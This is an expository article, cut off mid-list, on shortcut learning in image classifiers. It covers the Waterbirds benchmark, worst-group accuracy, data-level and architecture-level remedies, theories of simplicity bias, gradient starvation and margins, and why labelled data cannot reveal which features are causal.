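# Designing neural networks to be selective about which features they learn

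## Shortcuts, dataset corrections and changes to the model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as an image classifier, engineers feed it labelled pictures and adjust the weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels give the right answer for each picture but not the reason. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers call this failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the disease fairly well while making little use of the lungs themselves.

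The usual remedy is to correct the training data so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. The alternative is to change the network so that its design controls which properties of the input it learns and where it stores them. An important practical difference is that the two approaches require different knowledge beforehand.

### The waterbirds example

Much of the research relies on one dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from a separate collection. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background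 Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would therefore label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%.

A feature is a property of the input that a model can extract and use for its prediction. The shape of the bird is a core feature, because the task is meant to depend on it and it stays predictive when circumstances change. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not for the intended reason, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as labeling any bird on a water background a waterbird. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature,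 so Waterbirds has four groups. The 240 training images in the two small groups are bias-conflicting examples, in which the background points to the wrong label.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the distinction formally. They split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and compare the data a model trains on with the data it meets in use. Written with probabilities of the label $y$, their two conditions are:

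$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

In training, somebody who already knows the core feature can still improve a guess about the label by looking at the spurious one. In deployment the extra look is worthless. (A causal feature, in the formal literature, is something narrower: a direct cause of the label in the process that generated the data.)

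Taken literally, the definition fits Waterbirds only if the network recognises birds imperfectly. The species determines the label, so a network that recognised every species without error would gain nothing from the background. But some birds are small, partly hidden or unfamiliar, and in the training set the background removes most of the resulting uncertainty about the label.

Which feature counts as core also depends on what the classifier is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the same birds were to be sorted by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

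### Ordinary training and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For a model with weights $\theta$ and $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, it looks for

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

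Every example counts equally in this sum. On Waterbirds, the background rule classifies 95% of the examples correctly, and the objective doesn't penalize using it. Standard networks also tend to rely on features that simple functions can exploit, which is known as simplicity bias, and a lake is usually simpler to detect than a bird's bill.

Average accuracy can hide the result. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images:

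| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The classifier gets 961 images right, an average accuracy of 96.1%, but it misidentifies most waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. *HSFM* (2026), a method for classification under spurious correlations, writes this quantity as $\min_g \text{Acc}_g(f)$ for a classifier $f$ and groups $g$. Because worst-group accuracy can be high only if the model does well on every group, it is the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut.

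The same pattern appears in real results. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. It classified the training images perfectly in all four groups, but on new images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the few bias-conflicting training images without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so perfect training accuracy in a small group is not evidence that the shortcut is gone.

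More recently, Roder and Schweighofer measured accuracies of 93.6% overall and 74.9% in the worst group for the same type of network. The two averages are not quite comparable, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, whereas Roder and Schweighofer weighted every test image equally, and half of each bird type in the test set appears on the unusual background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 bias-conflicting images from training, worst-group accuracy under ERM fell to 33.4%.

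### Correlations in the world and correlations from sampling

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations by whether the correlation would still appear in a perfect sample of the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would contain that correlation, and the survey classes it as world-induced. Collecting more photographs in the same way would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but could not remove it.

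Results from models trained on very large datasets support this. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. On Waterbirds it still recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). That paper's own model, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to the background after training on only 12 million pairs, so the difference was evidently not due to the quantity of data. The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Roder and Schweighofer, for example, found a worst-group accuracy of just 31.5% for CLIP. When they prompted Qwen3-VL, a newer model that takes images and text, to ignore the background, it reached 86.5% accuracy overall and 70.6% in the worst group.

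A sampling-induced correlation, by contrast, comes from how people gathered the data. Suppose one photographer, who signs every picture, supplied the waterbirds and nobody signed the landbirds. The signature then predicts the label only in that dataset. Such correlations can arise even when everyone is careful. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied four public collections of chest X-rays with different disease rates. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.82% of the images in one and 1.31% in another. When researchers pool two collections, the marks that identify an image's source start to predict illness, though they carry no information about it within either collection.

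Compton and colleagues trained models to predict nine diagnostic labels, using images from one collection or two, and tested them on both collections. In 43% of the settings, adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from that collection. In 37 of these 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a model would label correctly by relying on which hospital an image came from, and fell for the others. This is strong evidence that the models had learned that shortcut.

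Different sampling can in principle remove a correlation that sampling created. When the correlation exists in the world, someone has to look for rare counterexamples, such as pelicans in forests, or else intervene on the dataset or the model.

### What dataset corrections do and what they must know

A dataset correction changes the examples or their weights but not the model. One such correction, cleaning, removes the spurious feature, for instance by masking a hospital's token or cropping out a signature. Cleaning requires knowing what the feature is and where it appears in each image. Both vary from field to field, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* concludes that no general cleaning method exists.

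Augmentation creates new examples that break the link between a spurious feature and the label. Roder and Schweighofer train an auxiliary network to separate bird from background, using 287 Waterbirds images with the foreground marked patch by patch. A second network fills in the area where the bird was, and the program then pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The procedure works even when the original data contains no bias-conflicting examples, but someone must know in advance that the background is the source of the bias.

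Balancing drops or repeats images until each type of bird appears equally often on each background. It needs a group label for every image and enough images in the rarest group. Cutting every Waterbirds group down to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 images.

Reweighting by group keeps all the images and multiplies the loss on those from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues' related technique, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Both need the group label of every training image. Some methods try to avoid needing these labels by training a first network briefly and treating the images it fits poorly as the rare groups. This assumes that the first network learns the shortcut, and inferred groups generally work less well than true ones, as Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) note in *OccamNets*.

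Surveys do not agree on how to classify reweighting. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classifies reweighting, along with group DRO, as a model-level method. A benchmark study, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), classifies resampling, which does much the same job as reweighting, as a data-centric technique. Reweighting changes only how much each example counts, not the network, so it is more natural to treat it as a dataset correction.

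The need for group labels is a serious obstacle outside research benchmarks because such labels are rarely available, as Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They also point out that if the images set aside for tuning a method contain hardly any bias-conflicting examples, engineers cannot reliably tell which settings work. Corrections that only rebalance existing images cannot help when the training set contains no such examples.

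### What a change to the model can act on

Many different rules can fit the same training data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one of them over the others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to four sources: the architecture of the network, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights. Dataset corrections change the training data. A toy experiment in the same paper shows that the architecture can also have a large effect on which rule the network learns.

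Geirhos and colleagues describe a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects moved. They note that a convolutional network's design would have ruled out this shortcut, because it scans the whole image with the same small filters, which makes absolute position hard to use. This approach would not have required altering pictures or labeling groups, but the designer would have had to assume that position does not matter for the task.

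Changing several other parts of a network can also influence which features it learns. One is depth, since each additional layer lets the network compute a more complicated function of the image. Shrestha and colleagues built networks with exits partway through, so that images the early layers can already classify go no deeper. They also changed pooling, which combines evidence from different locations in the image. Conventional pooling averages over all locations, including the background, whereas their version gives more weight to a few.

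A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and uses attention to set how much each patch draws on every other. The standard formula turns every matching score into a positive weight, so even a badly matching patch of background contributes something. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) computes a second set of weights that is largest for the worst matches and subtracts it from the first. It then clips the results to a minimum just above zero and rescales them to sum to one, so patches with poor matches lose nearly all their influence.

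*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output, influences how strongly a network prefers simple solutions. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes methods that add an extra output head or a parallel network to learn the shortcut, which is meant to encourage the main network to ignore it.

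Designers can even leave the network's layout alone and control which weights each training example may update. During training, the gradient, a signal computed from the loss, determines how each weight changes. The technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks this signal so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. For instance, pictures of empty lakes and forests could update only one block of units, which an engineer could later switch off.

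These designs rely on a general assumption about features instead of knowledge about individual images. The networks of Shrestha and colleagues need no group labels, but their preference for using few image locations probably helps only where the core feature is compact. If the spurious feature is a small signature in the corner, the networks might well favour it.

Changes to the architecture and to the training objective both count as designing a selective network when they determine which features it learns, and the two can be hard to separate. The exits in those networks are new components, but the preference for few locations comes from a penalty in the loss. Domain-adversarial training adds an output that predicts the background, then reverses the gradient flowing from that output into the shared layers, which discourages them from encoding the background. Other methods change only the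 loss and still determine which features remain after training.

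## Why standard networks prefer some features over others

An ordinary network already selects among the features in its training data, and every selective design tries to change that selection. Differences in how well features predict the label cannot fully explain which ones a network uses. Networks trained on Waterbirds, for example, rely heavily on the background even though the bird predicts the label better.

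### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given model can extract the feature from the input. To vary one while holding the other fixed, they generate artificial data from two hidden numbers, a spurious feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. For each example the generator picks a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$ and then draws

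$$(z_s, z_c) \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, $\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i))$, and it rises with $\mu_i$. In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, the spurious feature has a predictivity of at most 0.9, and the covariance $\sigma_{sc}$ is 0.6.

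The generator builds the network's input from the two numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$. It multiplies each by a factor $\alpha_i$, called its amplification, places it along a random direction $w_i$ in a 100-dimensional space, and adds the results: $x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$. In a photograph, a feature that covers more pixels has a higher amplification. Amplification does not change what a feature reveals about the label, because a classifier could cancel a factor of 64 by making the matching weights 64 times smaller. A second setting, nesting, passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before the addition, so a model must undo more steps to recover it.

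Some reliance on the spurious feature is reasonable here, since both features are noisy and each adds information. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, for example, the optimal rule gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the spurious one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with an optimal classifier. They run both on a grid of $n = 900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and calculate

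$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \left| \sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i}) \right| - \left| \sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i}) \right| \right),$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

With the decisions $\hat{y}_i$ coded as 0 or 1, reliance is $+1$ for a model that uses only the spurious feature and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature.

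When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the spurious feature even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units created it, both with tanh units, whose response is S-shaped, and with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In a test with a spurious feature of predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, the bias also grew with network depth, which gives some support to designs that limit depth, such as the early exits of Shrestha and colleagues. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the spurious one had a similar effect to amplification.

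The result also holds for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions, using the circle's colour as the spurious feature and the square's colour as the core feature. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, became more biased towards the circle's colour as the circle grew. At an availability ratio of four, it favoured the circle's colour even when that colour was less predictive than the square's.

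They then trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity was 0.99 and the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the bird. These interventions are stronger evidence than the accuracy gap alone, because they change how easy the background is to use without changing how well it predicts the label.

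### Why ReLU networks have the bias and linear ones do not

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which uses the fact that training a very wide network closely resembles kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture determines the similarity function, or kernel, which determines a set of basic patterns the model can combine into a prediction.

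For a linear network on the two-feature data, the kernel allows only one pattern of predictions. Amplifying a feature can only scale all the predictions up or down together, so it cannot shift the network's reliance from one feature to the other. A ReLU network's kernel also depends nonlinearly on the angle between two inputs, which adds a second pattern. Amplifying one feature changes the mix of the two patterns, and so changes which feature matters more.

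In this analysis, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu_i$. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. A feature that is right 60% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time if its amplification is a little over five times as large.

The proof covers two-layer networks, assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the analysed quantity, so it is tiny for small changes in amplification. The argument therefore explains the direction of the bias better than its size.

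### Simplicity bias and the amount of data

Simplicity bias can be so strong that a network learns only the simplest predictive feature and completely ignores more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data in which several features of different complexity each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the trained networks to guessing, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while randomising all the complex features left the score at 1.00. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent architectures.

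Networks can also learn simple features instead of more predictive ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, on tasks that depend on texture, networks learned from a few low-frequency components of the image (its coarse variations), even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the preference depends on the amount of training data. They treat a network as if it were compressing the labels of $N$ examples. A rule $p$ then has a total cost of

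$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that a rule based on the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut is cheaper below 10,000 examples and the core rule is cheaper above.

They tested the idea on a variant of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The images also carried watermarks from a large set of patterns specific to each environment, or source of data. These watermarks were highly predictive but took many bits to describe, so the theory predicts that a network ignores them when data is scarce and exploits them when it is plentiful. More data should therefore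 reduce reliance on simple shortcuts but can increase reliance on complex ones.

### How learning one feature slows the learning of another

A preference at the start of training would matter less if the network later learned the core feature anyway. One obstacle is the loss function. For a task with two labels, let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $m = y f(x)$ the margin, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The usual loss, called logistic loss or cross-entropy, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If the output is a weighted sum of features, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j z_j$, then one example pushes the weight $w_j$ in the direction

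$$\frac{y z_j}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ depends on the total margin $m$, whichever feature produced it. At the start of training, the margin is near zero and the factor is about 0.5. Suppose the network soon learns to detect water, which raises the margin on typical waterbird images to 5. The factor falls to 0.0067, so the gradient for learning the bird's shape from each of those images is about one seventy-fifth as strong as it was at the start. Only the bias-conflicting images still produce a strong gradient, and a large network can memorise those few.

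*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrate it with two classes of two-dimensional points that only a curved boundary can separate. A network with 500 hidden units learns the curve and uses both coordinates. If the points are shifted slightly, so that a straight line fits through a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation methods such as dropout did not restore the curve.

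Their formal definition considers the network's final response $z_j^*$ to feature $j$ and the strength $s_i$ of feature $i$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a very wide network with two slightly coupled features. "Feature" here means a direction in the network's linearised response to the training data, which need not match a visible property such as colour. As Hermann and colleagues point out, strength in this sense also combines predictivity with availability.

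The analysis led to a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2$. On a version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale digits, which cannot use colour, reached 73.0%. The network with spectral decoupling had still learned colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary one on blank coloured images. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment, so the result shows that the penalty can change which feature dominates, but doesn't show that engineers could find the right setting without such data.

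### Why large margins favour shortcuts

Starvation explains why a network learns a second feature slowly. It is less clear why the network keeps the shortcut when the core feature alone could fit every training example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study this question with a linear model. Their inputs have the form

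$$x = [B z,\; y,\; \delta],$$

where $z$ is a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, $B$ is a factor that amplifies it, the second coordinate is the label itself, and $\delta$ is random noise. They trained on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates and $B = 10$, then reversed the spurious correlation for the test. The model fitted all the training data, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even though one coordinate contained the answer. It had used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

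When a linear model can fit every example, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The spurious feature alone requires a weight of only 0.1, so the sum is 0.01, but it misclassifies the bias-conflicting examples.

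The model can correct the bias-conflicting examples by memorising their noise. When there are many noise coordinates, small weights spread across all of them can greatly raise the margin of a few examples while barely affecting the others. With ten bias-conflicting examples and 1,000 noise coordinates, this correction adds about 0.04 to the sum of squared weights. Even allowing for the disturbance to other examples, the total is far below 1.

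Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when there are few bias-conflicting examples, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough. The model then depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, and does no better than chance on new bias-conflicting examples. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are almost unbiased, but the set-ups differ. Their inputs contain two features and no noise to memorise, and their classes overlap, so no linear model can fit every example. Evidently, a linear model can become biased when it is able to memorise the exceptions and the loss keeps falling as margins grow.

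Puli and colleagues propose making margins uniform. A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a spurious feature raises some margins and lowers others. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer coordinates than examples, any classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. They test four loss functions, including spectral decoupling, that discourage overly large margins. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious feature.

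| Labels available for tuning | Dataset | Ordinary training | Four margin-controlling losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Group labels | CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Group labels | CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Class labels only | Waterbirds | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Class labels only | CelebA | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Class labels only | CivilComments | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

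The improvement is consistent, although each figure averages only two runs. The rows with class labels only matter more in practice, because they show a benefit when nobody has marked the spurious feature in any image. Tuning also has a large effect. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.35% to 83.24%, but Puli and colleagues' better-tuned ordinary network reached 72.8% without it. Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight penalty alone could change the ordinary network's result by more than 20 percentage points.

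They also show that an assumption in the earlier theory of gradient starvation fails in their linear example. Spectral decoupling still works there, and uniform margins explain why. The guarantee requires a core feature that determines the label, so it does not extend to tasks where the label is uncertain, such as making a diagnosis from an inconclusive X-ray.

### A theorem for a nonlinear network

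Much of this theory concerns linear models or very wide networks that behave almost linearly. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network without this simplification. Each input is a list of $d$ values of $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1 x_2$, so it is $+1$ exactly when the first two values differ (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value, $x_3$, is a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $1 - \lambda$, and the rest are noise.

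Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, computing each update from a fresh random batch of examples. The theorem assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. It also assumes a very strong spurious correlation, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$, so that the share of bias-conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature predicts the correct label and 0% on the others. This result holds when there is at least roughly enough training data to learn XOR without the spurious feature present.

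The proof divides training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every unit pushes the prediction towards the spurious feature.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth in the weights on the spurious feature. The XOR component has a similar growth rate, but the term that gets its growth started is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of the phase the network's predictions follow $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.
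- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Margins on the majority of examples become large, which slows the growth of the spurious weights and suppresses the XOR component exponentially.

The XOR component falls behind before any suppression begins, because a product of two values gives a weaker initial gradient than a single value. Something like gradient starvation then prevents the XOR component from catching up.

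The theorem does not imply that shortcuts are permanent. In Phase II the weight on the spurious feature changes at each step by approximately

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}} \left(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar{\gamma})\right), \qquad \psi(\bar{\gamma}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar{\gamma}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{\gamma}$ the average size of the margins. Once $\psi(\bar{\gamma})$ exceeds $1 - \lambda$, the weight shrinks. If bias-conflicting examples make up a large enough fixed share of the data, this can happen early enough for the network to learn XOR, as it did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. Their proof for this case covers only an idealised single unit. In that model, reducing the share of bias-conflicting examples from 10% to 1% makes the XOR component grow more than four times as slowly.

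In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed much of this behaviour in experiments with logical functions. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations delayed the learning of the core feature, but with unlimited fresh data the network eventually learned it perfectly, even when the correlation was 0.99. Separate groups of units learned the two features, and the units for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned the core feature. On some tasks the network learned both features at the same time, which is a problem for methods that infer the rare groups from a briefly trained first network, because that network may already have learned part of the core feature.

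### Gradient descent or architecture

Researchers disagree about whether the preference for simple features comes mainly from gradient descent or from the architecture. To test this, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and, without training them, measured the complexity of the functions they computed, for instance by how rapidly the output varied across the input space. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

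They linked this to shortcuts by training networks on digits placed next to a band of colour that also predicted the label. They adjusted the complexity that each architecture favoured by changing a constant inside the activation function. At low complexity the networks relied on the colour, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate setting. Teney and colleagues later extended the idea by learning activation functions for particular datasets.

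A second line of evidence comes from sampling random networks until some fit the training data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that, in one such study, SGD was most likely to find the functions that were most common among these networks. In another, by Chiang and colleagues, randomly sampled networks that fitted the training data also worked on new examples. If random search gives similar results to SGD, the architecture probably accounts for most of the preference.

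Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison by Chiang and colleagues was flawed because its starting weights were so large that SGD in effect stopped early. With those weights, networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% with SGD and 82.8% with random sampling. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% and random sampling did not improve. Making the networks wider improved accuracy with SGD but had little effect with random sampling, so that benefit comes from gradient descent. Making them deeper reduced accuracy with both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images after training on very small datasets, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

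Batch size may also affect which features a network learns. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. On Colored MNIST, smaller batches reduced the bias towards the shortcut, and adding noise to the images increased it. Their theory assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem that SGD favours the shortcut does not necessarily contradict this theory, because the theorem requires batches large enough to average out most of the randomness.

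The evidence suggests that both the architecture and the loss contribute to a network's preference for some features over others. Hermann and colleagues changed this bias by replacing linear units with nonlinear ones, and Puli and colleagues changed it by altering only the loss. The effect of depth is still hard to explain. Hermann and colleagues found a greater shortcut bias in deeper networks, but the simplicity of untrained networks does not account for this, because Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found that random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth they tried.

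## Why labelled examples alone cannot show which features are causal

Engineers can alter a network's architecture or loss to change which features it tends to learn, but they still have to decide which features it should learn. Training data show how well each feature predicts the label, but in general not which features cause it, even with unlimited examples.

### Causal models and invariant features

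A structural causal model describes how a set of variables came about. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. For a label $Y$ with direct causes $PA(Y)$ and noise $U_Y$, the equation is

$$Y := f_Y(PA(Y), U_Y).$$

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, for instance by painting every digit red, while leaving the other equations alone.

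Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) note in *ZIN* that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, and they adopt the convention that invariant features are the direct causes of the label. Interventions on other variables do not change the equation that determines the label from its direct causes, so the probability of each label given those causes stays the same, even though the label's relationship to other features can change. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes are invariant in every environment if the label's equation and noise stay fixed. Without further assumptions, however, a set of features that includes effects of the label can also look invariant in all the available environments.

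Under this convention, the appearance of a bird in a photograph is a cause of the label if the label is what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture. If the label is the species itself, the appearance is an effect of it, although it is still the core feature.

### Two causal accounts of the same data

Lin and colleagues give an example with a binary label and two binary features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Half the data come from each of two environments, but nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. Two causal accounts fit these data.

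- **Shape causes the label.** The label matches the shape 75% of the time. The colour is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average.
- **Colour causes the label.** The label matches the colour 85% of the time. The shape is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average.

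Under either account, whether the shape matches the label is independent of whether the colour does once the environments are pooled. The probability of each combination is therefore a simple product:

| Features that match the label | If shape causes the label | If colour causes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
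| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

The columns are identical, so no analysis of the pooled examples can distinguish the accounts. The most accurate rule for these data is to follow the colour, which is right 85% of the time. If colour causes the label, this rule stays 85% accurate however the shapes change. If shape causes the label and the colours later match the label only 10% of the time, the rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while a rule based on shape would still be 75% accurate.

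### Coloured digits and their mirror image

In Colored MNIST, a digit's shape causes its label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) first labels each image by whether its digit is below 5, then flips a random 25% of these labels. Each image's colour is then chosen to match its final label, except in 20% and 10% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

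Lin and colleagues built a mirror image of this dataset, in which colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and shape is the spurious feature. In its test set, the shape matches the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with three other methods:

- Learning from failure (LfF) trains a second network to concentrate on examples that a biased first network gets wrong.
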